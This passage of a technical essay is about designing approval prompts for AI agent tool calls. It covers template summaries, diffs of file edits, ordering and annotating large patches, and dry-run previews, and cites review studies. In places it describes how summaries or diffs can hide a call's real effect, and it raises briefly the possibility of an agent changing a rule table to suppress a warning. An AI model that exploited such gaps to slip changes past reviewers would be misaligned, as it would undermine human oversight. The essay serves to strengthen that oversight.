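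A compromised lookup service could attach a trusted name to a thief's address, so Castillo and colleagues recommend that wallets also display the full address in some form. They also warn that a value can change the meaning of the sentence it is inserted into. For example, a token whose name includes "to vitalik.eth" could make a payment to somebody else read "Send 100 USDT to vitalik.eth to 0x123…". The same trick works against any template summary that inserts outside text, such as the subject line of a stranger's email, into a sentence. The trick is easier to spot if the approval card also prints each value on its own labelled line.

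A descriptor can also hide a field. The `never` rule hides it without checking its value. Two other rules spare the owner some reading but still catch unexpected values. With `ifNotIn`, the wallet hides the field only when its value is on a list of expected values. With `mustMatch`, the wallet always hides the field but checks its value, and should raise an error if it isn't on the list.

ERC-7730 is still a draft. Version 2.1.0 of the file format is current, the first version is deprecated, and a third is in development. According to Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730*, the wallet maker Ledger first wrote the standard, and a working group has since developed it. Developers publish descriptors in an open registry. According to Ledger, a wallet fetches the matching descriptor when its owner is about to sign.

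Someone still has to write descriptors for what Sourcify says are millions of contracts, and someone has to vouch for them, because a thief could use a false descriptor to deceive users. In the discussion thread *EIP-7730*, one participant proposes that wallets refuse to use a descriptor unless someone has signed a statement vouching for it. Another replies that wallets should also distinguish contracts that never had a descriptor from those whose descriptor was removed as malicious.

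OAuth, the protocol behind web pages that ask whether an app may access your account, solves part of this problem by making one organisation responsible for both checking requests and displaying them. RFC 9396, an extension published in 2023, lets an app describe the access it wants as structured JSON, such as a payment of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A". Each request has a type, and the server that asks for the user's consent must reject types it doesn't recognise, so it never has to display unfamiliar data. The standard leaves the design of the consent page to that server's developers.

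Agent tools could use descriptors like these, but the benefit depends on the tool. For `execute_sql`, a descriptor could add little beyond the fact that `query` contains SQL. Suppose the company instead offered an `extend_trial` tool that took a customer's ID and a new end date. A descriptor could then produce "Extend the trial of Ada Okafor (cus_0412) to 31 January 2027" without parsing SQL. Because the tool would accept only one customer, the mistake in call (a) couldn't happen.

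### What a card must never fold

Template summaries work best with a few short arguments. With a long list, they can hide important changes. "Send 'Price change' to 300 recipients" is accurate, but it would read the same if someone replaced a colleague's address with a journalist's. One of ERC-7730's examples has the same weakness. It describes a token distribution by its first recipient and the number of recipients, so a wallet owner couldn't see a change to any of the others.

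The client can group the addresses by domain and show "297 at example.com, 3 elsewhere", followed by the three exceptions. This works for a message to staff, but not for one to customers, whose addresses span many domains. If the user has a saved mailing list, the client can compare the addresses with it and report "Same 300 addresses as Newsletter" or list the differences. Otherwise it should show all 300 in a scrolling list, which is tedious but possible to read.

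Flags can do more damage in less space. Imagine a tool called `close_accounts`, which takes a list of accounts and an optional flag called `except`:

```json
{"accounts": ["ada@example.com"], "except": true}
```

With the flag set, the tool closes every account other than Ada's. A template written before the flag existed would display "Close 1 account: ada@example.com", the opposite of what will happen. Tying each renderer to a schema version prevents this, because the client falls back to indented JSON when the schema changes. The code change *fix(core): preserve tool_params for elicitations* instead uses a template that gives the arguments of a calendar call readable labels, such as "Calendar" for `calendar_id`, and adds any argument without a label under its original name. If two labels clash, the code abandons the template. But the test data includes a fourth argument called `ignored_after_limit`,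 so the terminal display apparently stops after three arguments and would omit a reversing flag in fourth place.

An omitted flag can matter as much as one that is present. If `notify_customers` defaults to true, a call that omits it will still send the emails. The schema may state the default, but in JSON Schema that is only a note for readers, and the server can behave differently. A renderer that prints flags only when they are true would also hide flags that the call does include, such as `"dry_run": false`.

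These cases suggest that the card must show any argument for which a different value could change the reviewer's decision, unless the client has compared the value with one the reviewer already accepts and shows the result. Such arguments include the action, its target, every recipient, amounts and their units, the conditions that select what a call affects, and any flag that widens or reverses the call's effect, even one left at its default. The client can collapse other arguments, such as a tracking number or a preferred page size. A schema doesn't distinguish the two kinds, so someone who understands the tool has to mark which arguments are safe to collapse. For an unknown tool, the client should show every argument.

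The rule is hard to apply to a 2,000-line document, because a single wrong sentence could be a reason to refuse, yet hardly anyone will read 2,000 lines in an approval prompt. seval would print the path and "(2000 lines)". A better card would add the document's headings and the address of every link, and state exactly how many lines it doesn't show, but the reviewer still wouldn't see the wrong sentence. The agent could instead save the text as a private draft, which is easy to undo, and ask for approval again before publishing it. The reviewer could open the draft in an editor before deciding. If the agent has changed only a few lines of an existing document, the client can compare the two versions and show just those lines.

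## Turning a file edit into a diff

To show a reviewer only the lines an edit changes, the client needs the file's text before and after the edit. An agent's payload rarely contains both in full, so the client has to work out at least one of them.

### What the agent sends

Agents describe file edits in three main formats. In search-and-replace, the payload gives a file's path, some text to find and the text to put in its place. Call (b) might look like this:

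```json
{
  "path": "config/trials.yaml",
  "oldString": "max_trial_days: 30",
  "newString": "max_trial_days: 60"
}
```

The argument names come from *Plan*, a design document for Keen Code, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. In a whole-file rewrite, the agent sends the path and the complete new text. A patch instead lists the lines to remove and add, with a few unchanged lines around them to mark the place. One agent may have tools for several kinds of edit. *feat(tools): add diff view for denied tools*, by Klukas, changes three editing tools in Crush, another terminal agent: one replaces a single piece of text, one makes several replacements in a file, and one writes a whole file.

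None of these formats suits a reviewer as it stands. The search-and-replace payload above doesn't show where in the file the text is or how often it occurs. In a rewrite of a 300-line file, one changed line is hard to find among the 299 others. A patch already looks like a diff, but the model wrote all of it, including the lines marked as unchanged. The program that applies the patch may also put the change somewhere unexpected. *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (Glodny, 2025) explains that the version-control program Git places a simple patch by its line numbers and surrounding lines, and tolerates some mismatch.

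### From edit call to diff

A client can avoid these problems by building the diff itself:

1. Read the current file from disk.
2. Apply the edit to a copy in memory. Stop if the text to find isn't there.
3. Compare the two texts and mark each line as removed, added or unchanged.
4. Group neighbouring changes into hunks and keep a few unchanged lines around each. Git usually keeps three on each side.
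5. Display the result, then ask for approval.
6. After approval, write exactly the text from step 2.

Keen Code's plan follows this order, and the tool requests permission only after the diff is on the screen. But if the comparison fails, the planned function returns an empty list and the tool requests permission anyway, so the reviewer would see a path and no changes. A client should treat a missing diff as an error or show the raw payload instead.

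For call (b), the steps produce this:

```diff
--- config/trials.yaml (current)
+++ config/trials.yaml (proposed)
@@ -12,7 +12,7 @@
   default_trial_days: 14
   reminder_days: 3
   require_card: false
-  max_trial_days: 30
+  max_trial_days: 60
   grace_days: 2
   on_expiry: downgrade
   time_zone: UTC
```

The numbers between the `@@` marks mean that the hunk covers seven lines, starting at line 12, in both versions of the file. The diff shows the edit exactly and takes a few seconds to read, but it doesn't show that the limit applies to every customer. If line 10 were the comment `# Limits for all accounts`, the reviewer wouldn't see it, because the hunk starts at line 12.

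When a diff shows a changed setting but not whom it affects, more lines of context or a better label on the hunk can help. Git puts the name of the surrounding function in a hunk's header, and a client could do the same with the comment or heading above a group of settings. If only the code that reads the setting shows whom it affects, no diff of the settings file will help, and the reviewer needs a preview of the effects.

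### How a program compares two texts

A program that compares two files looks for a common subsequence, which is a set of lines that appear in both files in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. *Diff and Longest Common Subsquence (LCS) with Hunt/Szymanski and Kuo/Cross algorithms* (2022) explains that the original Unix diff program, from the mid-1970s, finds the longest one. Lines outside it count as removed if they are in the old file and as added if they are in the new file.

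Finding the longest common subsequence is the same problem as finding the shortest edit. If the old file has N lines, the new one has M, and their longest common subsequence has L, the shortest diff contains D = N + M − 2L removed and added lines. Call (b) changes one line, so if `config/trials.yaml` has 40 lines, L = 39 and D = 40 + 40 − 78 = 2.

Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, treats finding the shortest diff as a search for a path across a grid. The old file's lines run along the top and the new file's down the side. A step to the right removes a line, a step down adds one, and each counts as one change. Where two lines match, a diagonal step keeps the line and doesn't count as a change. The path from the top left corner to the bottom right with the fewest changes gives the shortest diff. The algorithm finds how far it can get with no changes, then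 with one, then with two, following every diagonal as far as it goes. In the worst case, its running time grows with (N + M) × D, where N and M are the numbers of lines in the two files and D is the number of changes in the shortest diff. It is therefore fast when an edit is small, as most edits to existing files are.

There can be several shortest diffs. Suppose an agent adds an entry to a list of emails:

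```diff
 emails:
   - name: welcome
     send: true
+  - name: tips
+    send: true
   - name: reminder
     send: true
```

This diff describes the same change in the same number of lines:

```diff
 emails:
   - name: welcome
+    send: true
+  - name: tips
     send: true
   - name: reminder
     send: true
```

Both diffs are correct, with D = 5 + 7 − 10 = 2. But the second makes it look as if the agent switched on the welcome email and then inserted a new name above an existing setting.

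Git handles such cases with a rule that slides a block of changes up or down and prefers boundaries at less indented lines. In this example, the rule gives the first version. Glodny reports that Michael Haggerty, who developed the rule, picked the best position by hand in about 6,000 diffs and tuned the rule to match. Git's placement matched his about 40% of the time before the rule and more than 97% of the time with it. Adding the rule is an easy improvement for any client that has its own comparison code.

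### Longer diffs that read better

The shortest diff is sometimes hard to read. Myers's algorithm will match blank lines and lone braces if that makes the diff shorter, which can mix old and new code together. Git offers two alternatives, patience and histogram. Patience starts with lines that occur exactly once in each version of the file, such as the opening line of a function. It matches as many of these as it can without changing their order, then compares the lines between them. Histogram looks for a block of consecutive matching lines, preferring long blocks and rare lines. It marks that block as unchanged and repeats the search above and below it.

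Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019), in *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?*, compared Git's histogram diff algorithm with its default, Myers. In one example, a developer had added a check before an existing line in a function that loads an icon. Myers matched up braces and blank lines, so the existing line appeared as both removed and added. Histogram kept that line in place and showed the check as a new block above it.

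Two of the researchers independently judged 377 changes, which they drew at random from 21,590 files where the algorithms disagreed.

| Type of change | Histogram better | Myers better | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (243) | 62.6% | 16.9% | 20.6% |
| Comments and other text (134) | 13.4% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

A reviewer would gain less from histogram than these figures suggest, because the two algorithms usually place changes the same way. In the 14 Java projects that supplied most of the sample, they differed in only 1.4% to 7.6% of changed files. The judges rated how well each diff reflected what the developer had done, and didn't measure whether readers found more mistakes with histogram.

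Glodny shows that histogram also has a weakness: moving one line from the top of a file to the bottom can make it mark everything in between as changed. On Git's own history, all the algorithms finished 95% of comparisons in under half a millisecond, so a client could run both histogram and Myers and show the Myers diff whenever the histogram diff is much longer. Either diff is accurate, because applying it to the old file produces exactly the new one.

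### Words, moves and whitespace

A line diff shows the whole line even if only one character changed. This hardly matters in call (b), but in a 200-word paragraph a reviewer could easily miss a deleted "not". Git can colour just the changed words, and a client can do the same within each pair of removed and added lines. When the agent has rewritten most of a sentence, the few unchanged words split the colouring into fragments, so the client should colour the whole line instead.

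Moved text is harder to check. A line diff shows a moved function as a long removal and a long addition, which the reviewer has to compare to be sure that nothing in the function changed. Git can give moved lines their own colour, but doesn't by default. This option is worth turning on in an approval prompt because a line that the agent altered during the move no longer matches the original, so it keeps the ordinary colours and stands out.

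Many diff programs can ignore changes in spaces and tabs. This is convenient for languages in which indentation only affects appearance, but in Python and YAML it changes what the file means. If an agent removed the two spaces before `max_trial_days`, the setting would no longer belong to the group above it, and the software might stop applying any limit. A diff that ignored whitespace would be empty. Under the fidelity test, an approval prompt can fade whitespace changes but should never omit them.

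### Comparing syntax trees

A program can also compare code by its structure, by parsing each version into a syntax tree and comparing the trees. In a syntax tree, a function is a node and its statements are nodes beneath it. GumTree, the best-known algorithm of this kind, first matches nodes between the two trees. It then produces a list of operations of four types, which are move, delete, update and insert, according to *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020). If a developer wraps ten lines in a new `if` statement, a line diff may show ten re-indented lines, whereas a tree diff can show one new statement with the old code moved inside it.

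Difftastic is a command-line tool that applies this idea to more than 30 languages. According to its documentation, it ignores line breaks that only spread a statement over more lines, and it distinguishes meaningful whitespace from indentation. When it can't parse a file, it falls back to a line diff by default, so that it never reports two different files as the same. It is slow on files with many changes, and its developers admit that its side-by-side view can be confusing.

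*A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024) cites experiments in which tree diffs improved professional developers' understanding of complex changes. But it also finds that tree diff tools often produce edits that don't reflect what the programmer meant to do. *A Differential Testing Approach for Evaluating Abstract Syntax Tree Mapping Algorithms* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2021) estimated that GumTree's matching step produced inaccurate matches in 20% to 29% of file revisions, and that two other algorithms did no better. A wrong match could lead a reviewer to believe that the agent had moved a function when it had deleted it and written a similar one.

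Readers may also find a tree diff hard to use. *Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (2024) points out that it requires some knowledge of syntax trees, and *BDiff* (2025) argues that code reviewers usually need to understand the textual change first. Starting with the text also suits approval, because the text is what the client will write to disk.

*Rasoi* (2026) studies a situation closer to the reviewer's. It reports interviews with developers who used a tool that draws diagrams of how an agent's edit changed a program's structure. Several checked the diagram to see whether the agent had changed only the parts they expected, and some noticed unexpected side effects. One said that seeing the modified files in the diagram "gained my trust". These accounts suggest that a structural overview helps reviewers judge an edit's scope, but reviewers can also trust a bad edit, and interviews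 can't show how often that happened.

### Edits that a simple diff handles badly

**Ambiguous searches.** Suppose the settings file contains `max_trial_days: 30` twice, first for personal accounts and then for businesses. Keen Code's planned tool replaces only the first match unless the agent asks for all of them, so it would change the personal limit even if the agent meant the business one. The payload would be the same whichever limit the agent meant, but a careful reviewer might spot the mistake from the line number and neighbouring settings in the diff. It's safer for the tool to refuse an ambiguous search and have the agent send a longer passage.

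When the agent asks to replace every match, the client should show the number of replacements above the first hunk. When one call contains several edits, some may fail, and the diff shows only those that worked. Crush counts the edits it applied, records the ones that failed, and can add a note about the failures to the diff. Without that note, a reviewer might approve part of a change that only works as a whole.

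An agent may read a file, work for ten minutes and then send a complete rewrite. If a colleague has added a line in the meantime, the rewrite will delete it. The procedure compares the rewrite with the file on disk because a diff against the copy the agent read would not show that deletion.

The file can also change while the prompt is open. Keen Code's plan is to read the file before asking for permission and write the complete new text afterwards, and it lists no second read in between. If a colleague changed `require_card` to true while the prompt was open, the approved edit to `max_trial_days` would silently change it back. To prevent this, the client can hash the file as well as the payload, and ask again with a new diff if the file has changed before the write.

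Glodny describes how Git can merge the two changes automatically by comparing both versions with the one they started from. But he also found that some merges succeeded and still duplicated a change or missed a conflict. The merged file is new text that nobody has approved, so it needs its own diff.

If an agent re-indents a 300-line file and changes one number, a line diff marks nearly every line. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) lists six kinds of trivial difference in agent-written code and filters out some of them by comparing syntax trees, which leave out comments and formatting. This is useful for studying an agent's progress, but it hides too much for approval, because a comment can turn off a security checker for its line.

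A more cautious way for a client to separate formatting changes from other changes is to run the project's own formatter on the old text in memory and compare the result with the new text. The remaining differences are changes the formatter didn't make, in this case one number. The reviewer sees that change first and can open the full diff in one step. If the project has no formatter, the client can ask the agent to send the formatting as a separate edit.

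Line-by-line diffs work poorly for files that people don't read as text. One new dependency can change thousands of lines in a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package a program uses. The client can compare the old and new lock files and list only the packages that differ. For a binary file, Git's numeric summary prints dashes instead of line counts, so a reviewer learns only that the file changed. File sizes would add a little more information, and images can be shown before and after. Jupyter notebooks store code, results and encoded images together as JSON, so rerunning one can produce a large diff even when the code is the same. Comparing notebooks cell by cell, with code separate from results, keeps code changes visible.

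**Deletions and permissions.** A deleted file produces a diff in which every line is red, and a hurried reviewer might take it for a big edit. Git adds a header line that marks the file as deleted. Permission changes are easier to miss because the text stays the same. If an agent makes a script executable, a comparison of contents finds nothing. Git reports the change in two lines of its own:

```text
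old mode 100644
new mode 100755
```

Few reviewers will know these codes, so a prompt should say "now executable".

**Edits by command.** An agent can also change a file without using an editing tool. According to Warp's *Agent code diffs and review*, the agent in Warp, a terminal program, falls back to commands such as `sed` for repositories on remote machines or in Docker containers. Call (b) could then arrive like this:

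```bash
sed -i 's/max_trial_days: 30/max_trial_days: 60/' config/trials.yaml
```

The effect is the same, but the payload contains no new text to compare. To show a diff, the client would have to run the command on a copy of the file first.

### Where the diff appears

Terminal agents print the diff in the conversation. Crush used to remove it if the reviewer refused the edit. Klukas's change keeps it on screen under a warning, so the reviewer can still look at it while telling the agent what to do differently. Keen Code's plan separates the diff from the permission request, so a user who allows edits for the whole session still sees each diff, but the agent no longer waits for an answer.

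Warp opens the diff in a built-in editor instead. The reviewer moves between hunks and files with the arrow keys, then presses Enter to accept, E to edit the text, or R to describe a correction and get a new diff from the agent. If the user has set code diffs to "Always allow", Warp applies them without showing them for review.

Code editors tend to collect the changes in a review panel. An older version of Cursor's documentation describes a bar for accepting or rejecting one file at a time, and an option to reject unwanted lines and accept the rest. Accepting only some of the changes works well when they are independent. But if an agent renames a setting in one file and updates the code that reads it in another, accepting only one of the two changes breaks the program.

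A reviewer who edits or partly accepts a diff creates a version of the file that is not in the agent's context. The client should save exactly that version and send it to the agent. Otherwise the agent's next search-and-replace may look for text that no longer exists, or its next rewrite may undo the reviewer's correction.

Some clients could save an edit before the user approves it, then undo it if the user rejects it. This is harmless for most source code, but a program that automatically reloads its settings from `config/trials.yaml` might apply the 60-day limit before anyone had looked at the diff. *VibeJam* (2026), a research platform for studying web development with agents, applies edits early in a safer setting. Users can preview the edited website in an isolated frame before they accept or reject the agent's edits for a file or for the whole project.

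## Arranging and annotating a large patch

A reviewer can read the diff of call (b) in a few seconds, but an agent may change dozens of files in one patch. Each hunk still shows exactly what would change, but the reviewer has to decide where to start, what to skim and when to stop. The client can help by arranging the patch and adding notes to it.

An annotated diff has notes on particular lines or hunks, such as "Removes a test of the trial limit" beside a deleted test. A summary describes the whole patch at once, for example "Updates trial settings and reminder emails". A reviewer cannot tell whether the summary is accurate or what it omits without reading the entire patch. A note can also be wrong, but the reviewer can compare it with the lines beside it.

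Reviewers can also write notes to the agent. The browser page by Zhuang and colleagues lets a reviewer approve hunks one at a time and attach instructions to single lines.

### File order

Code review tools usually list files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to follow that order. Bacchelli (2022) presents figures from an earlier study in which more than half of reviews began with the first file, and almost 40% of moves between files went to the next one in the list.

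Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested in *First Come First Served* whether a file's position in a code change affects which bugs reviewers find. They wrote a Java change of five short files and planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. For some of the 106 participants, they swapped the bugs' positions. One bug denied a discount to customers at membership level 2. The other was a missing `break` statement, which doubled the shipping cost to the UK.

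| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when it came last. The difference for the missing `break` could easily be due to chance. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. More than 70% said that a bug's position had not influenced whether they found it, so reviewers can't be relied on to notice the effect and correct for it.

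In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for a similar effect in 330,343 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's developers review before accepting). They counted a file as having an escaped bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix in that file. The rate rose only from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. This is weak evidence about what reviewers missed, because a measure that flags more than half of all files probably counts a lot of ordinary maintenance.

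Their figures on comments are more informative. Each additional file in a pull request lowered by about 8.7% the odds that a given file received any comment. At that rate, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60%.

There is less evidence that a better order helps. In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to an open-source program. In theory, reviewers should work more efficiently when related parts appear together. The results leaned that way but were not statistically significant, and the experiment had fewer participants than the researchers had calculated they needed.

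### Size and tangled changes

Size had a clearer effect in the same experiment, with reviewers finding a larger share of the defects in small changes. Baum and colleagues also measured working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task. Developers with more working memory were moderately better at finding delocalised defects, which a reader can detect only by combining knowledge of several parts of the code, but working memory made almost no difference for other defects. A client can reduce the load on memory by putting related hunks on the same screen.

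Splitting a patch can make it smaller and separate unrelated work. Developers call a patch tangled if it mixes purposes, such as a new feature and a reorganisation of old code. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) gave 28 developers and students a patch with about 100 changed lines in seven files of a small arcade game. The patch added behaviour for one enemy and moved a method shared by all the enemies. Half the participants received it as one pull request, and the other half received it as two.

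Di Biase and colleagues report that the benefit is fewer false positives, meaning complaints about correct code. This matters for approval because a false alarm sends the agent to change something that worked. They also describe an earlier study by Tao and Kim, in which students did better on review tasks when the changes were separated and took about as long.

Smaller patches are not always better, though. In Rahman and colleagues' data, pull requests of two or three files had some of the highest bug rates, perhaps because reviewers had too little context. Limiting the number of files per patch can also separate edits that depend on each other, which splitting by purpose avoids.

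### Patches written by agents

None of these experiments used agent-written patches. Fregnan and colleagues wrote their own code, and the two experiments on order and splitting used changes to existing programs. Rahman and colleagues' analysis did not distinguish human-written from agent-written changes. The effect of position probably also applies to agent-written patches, since it depends more on the reader than on the author. But agents may make different mistakes, and reviewers may read differently when they know who wrote the code.

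In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to test whether people review code differently when told that AI generated it. Thirty-two practitioners reviewed four Python files, with some passages labelled as generated by a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI. In fact, people had written all the code before October 2021. Other participants saw each labelled passage without its label, so the researchers could compare how people read identical code.

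Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by about 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line passage. The researchers treat short eye jumps between resting points as a sign of close reading, but the length of the jumps did not change. Several participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye tracker showed only that they had spent more time on it. The experiment did not measure whether they found more defects.

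The label also served as a note on the code, because it included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as documentation, and others as a requirement, looking back and forth to check that the code matched it. An approval prompt could encourage this comparison by printing the user's request beside the hunks meant to fulfil it.

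Reviewers may need such help more with agent-written code than with human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects practitioners' complaints that agent-written code arrives without a rationale, so they have to reconstruct its intent. Reviewers may also scrutinize it less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that developers accepted pull requests co-authored with AI faster, and with fewer recorded comments, than human-only ones, though simpler changes could also explain the difference. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), researchers still need controlled studies of how AI-authored pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue and their tendency to trust automation.

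### Arranging the files

Suppose the agent had included call (b) in a larger patch that also changed reminder emails and renamed a variable. The client could open the review with this list:

```text
24 files, 61 hunks

Trial settings                       1 file, 1 hunk
  config/trials.yaml

Reminder emails                      4 files, 9 hunks
  package.json                       adds 1 dependency
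  package-lock.json
  src/reminders.js
  tests/reminders.test.js            deleted

Rename trialEnd to trialEndDate      19 files, 51 hunks, folded
  No other change in these files
```

It takes four steps to produce such a list:

1. **Group hunks by purpose.** The agent can propose the groups, since it knows why it made each edit. The client should check that every hunk appears in exactly one group and put any leftovers under "Ungrouped". Otherwise, a change could disappear from the review because the agent forgot to list it.
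2. **Put consequential files first.** These include files that control permissions, dependencies, the build and deployment, along with settings that affect many people. A one-line edit to such a file can matter more than a hundred lines elsewhere. The client can order the groups by their most consequential file and show that file first within its group, which keeps related changes together.
3. **Fold mechanical changes.** For the rename, the client replaces every `trialEnd` in the old files with `trialEndDate` and compares the result with the agent's version. If they are identical, it can fold the file. If anything else differs, the file stays open.
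4. **State what is folded.** The label should give the number of files and hunks and describe exactly what the client compared. The reviewer should be able to open any of them.

Fixed rules in code should decide which hunks to fold, because a model that folded hunks that seemed mechanical could hide a serious change by mistake. Even a verified rename can do harm, for example by breaking another program that still expects the old name, so its label should read "No other change in these files" rather than "Safe".

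This order follows from the experiments, but none of them tested it. Baum and colleagues' principles for ordering a review offer some support. They recommend keeping related parts together, giving information before the reader needs it, and making the grouping visible. When the first two conflict, they prioritize keeping related parts together. Rahman and colleagues add that reviewers should be able to see why a tool put a file first and to change the order.

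### Notes from fixed rules

A fixed rule compares the old and new versions of a file and adds a note when it finds a particular kind of change.

| Rule | What the client compares | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A dependency was added | The lists of packages before and after | It can't judge whether the package is trustworthy |
| A test was deleted | The names of the tests before and after | A renamed test looks like a deletion |
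| A test was switched off | Markers that tell the test program to skip a test | A test can also become useless without a marker |
| An account-wide limit changed | The setting's value and a table of what each setting affects | The table may be out of date |

The last rule applies to call (b). The annotated diff could look like this:

```text
  14     require_card: false
  15  -  max_trial_days: 30
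  15  +  max_trial_days: 60
         RULE  Applies to all customers. Raised from 30 to 60.
  16     grace_days: 2
```

With the note, a reviewer who knows that the request concerned one customer has a reason to refuse.

To produce the note, the client has to parse the file as YAML so that it can tell this setting from one with the same name in another group. It also needs a table that lists `max_trial_days` as applying to all customers. Someone who understands the code that reads the setting has to write that entry and update it if the company later introduces separate limits for businesses. The client should use the version of the table from before the patch, because otherwise the agent could remove the warning by changing the table along with the setting.

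The rule works without the conversation or the customer database, so it can't show that the change goes beyond the request or count the customers who are now on trial. It still supplies the fact that the reviewer of call (b) most needs.

### Notes from a model

A model can comment on problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a date calculation that fails in February. The client sends the model the diff, the surrounding code and preferably the user's request, and asks it to include the file, the line number and the exact text of the line with each comment. If the text doesn't match the patch, the client should discard the comment or show it separately, because even a correct comment would waste the reviewer's time if it were attached to the wrong line.

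A matching line shows only that the comment is in the right place. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI review comments can be redundant or poorly grounded in the code. It also notes that an AI author and an AI reviewer may fail in the same ways if they rely on related models, although its data can't show how often this happens. Using a reviewer model from a different developer might help. The client should also mark which notes came from a model, since a rule that flags deleted tests and a model's opinion of a function deserve different levels of trust.

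Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied how such comments affect reviewers. They planted 48 quality issues in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers started a third of the reviews with no comments, a third with comments by GPT-4, and a third with comments that covered every planted issue and that the researchers presented as automatically generated.

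| | No comments | GPT-4 comments | Complete comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied comments (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that the reviews covered, taken together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers focused mainly on the places the comments pointed to. The table only partly supports this. The researchers recorded which lines people commented on, not where they looked, and reviews that start from the same comments will overlap even if every developer reads the whole program. Developers given GPT-4's comments also added nearly five issues of their own on average.

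The planted issues are stronger evidence. GPT-4's comments covered 42% of them on average, yet the developers who started from those comments ended with a median of 50%, the same as developers who started without them. If the developers with comments had also found half of the issues GPT-4 missed, they would have reached about 70%. The missed issues may have been harder to find, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these developers searched the rest of the code less carefully.

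The GPT-4 comments led reviewers to report more issues, but two outside developers rated the extra issues from GPT-4 as less severe than the planted ones. The comments did not save time or make reviewers more confident.

Participants reviewed whole programs of 75 to 528 lines rather than diffs, and people had written or translated the code. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current models would probably miss fewer issues, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with one. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) calls starting a review from AI comments counterproductive, but it relies on Tufano and colleagues for that claim. Its own study compares ChatGPT's comments with those of human reviewers.

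### Why notes might help, and why they might not

The case for notes rests on four premises:

1. **Reviewers can't give every line of a large patch their full attention.** This is well supported. Reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in large changes, and the last file gets less time than the first.
2. **Software can identify some of the lines that most need attention.** Rules can do this reliably for changes such as new dependencies. Models can cover more kinds of problem, with more mistakes.
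3. **A note draws attention to its line.** In the eye-tracking experiment, a label alone was enough to make people look longer.
4. **The extra attention leads reviewers to catch more mistakes.** This is the weakest premise. Khojah and colleagues didn't measure it, and GPT-4's comments did not help developers find more of the planted issues.

Even if all four are true, notes can do harm overall, because reviewers may assume that lines without notes are safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer finds half of all mistakes in a plain diff. With notes, the same reviewer finds 90% of the mistakes on marked lines but only 30% of the others. If *m* is the share of mistakes on marked lines, the reviewer finds 0.9*m* + 0.3(1 − *m*) of all mistakes, which is more than half only when *m* is more than a third. If *m* is a fifth, the reviewer finds 42% of the mistakes, fewer than in the plain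 diff.

There is also evidence against this objection. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, expected that an existing comment about one bug would make reviewers overlook bugs of other kinds. According to Fregnan and colleagues' account of the experiment, the comment instead reminded reviewers of a kind of bug they don't usually look for, and didn't make them overlook others. Even if one comment from a colleague works as a reminder, reviewers may mistake nine comments from a tool for a finished review.

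A client can answer the objection by marking coverage as well as findings. For the 24-file patch, it could show this below the list of files:

```text
Rules     24 of 24 files: dependencies, tests, account-wide limits
Model     23 of 24 files: package-lock.json was too long
You       3 of 24 files opened

A line without a note may still be wrong.
```

Reviewers can now tell what a missing note means, because they can see that no rule checks for faulty date calculations and that the model never read one of the files. Rahman and colleagues recommend similar marks to show which files a reviewer has opened, commented on or left untouched, because a pull request with many comments can look thoroughly reviewed even if the comments all concern a few files.

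Coverage marks could create the same problem if reviewers treat "23 of 24 files" as a score and look no further. The client should therefore name the checks and avoid a green tick. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing automated comments only after reviewers have submitted their own. This would suit model-written notes on a large patch, where a second look is worth the delay. Notes from rules can appear from the start, since a reviewer needs to know that `max_trial_days` applies to everyone to judge the line properly.

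## Dry-run previews

A dry-run preview can sometimes show how many customers a change would affect before the change becomes final, which neither a card for call (a) nor a rule for call (b) can do.

Five different things go by that name:

| Kind | What happens | What it touches | What it would show for call (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation only | Software checks the request and stops before carrying it out | No stored data | The SQL is valid and the account may run it |
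| Computed plan | Software reads the current state and works out the changes | Real data, by reading it | 37 matching rows |
| Rolled-back transaction | The database makes the change, reports it and undoes it | Real data, briefly | 37 rows with old and new values, or an error |
| Staged copy | The action runs on a separate copy | The copy | 37 rows, if the copy is up to date |
| Model's prediction | A model describes the effects it expects | Nothing | Perhaps 1 row |

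A preview can also show a model's prediction of a call's results, which can look like a dry run on the screen even though the call was not run. ToolEmu, for example, uses a language model to imitate the results of tool calls. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a result is what the model expects the call to do, not what the code does. For call (a), a model that had misread `%ada%` would probably predict one changed row. A client that shows a prediction should label it as one and keep it separate from measured results.

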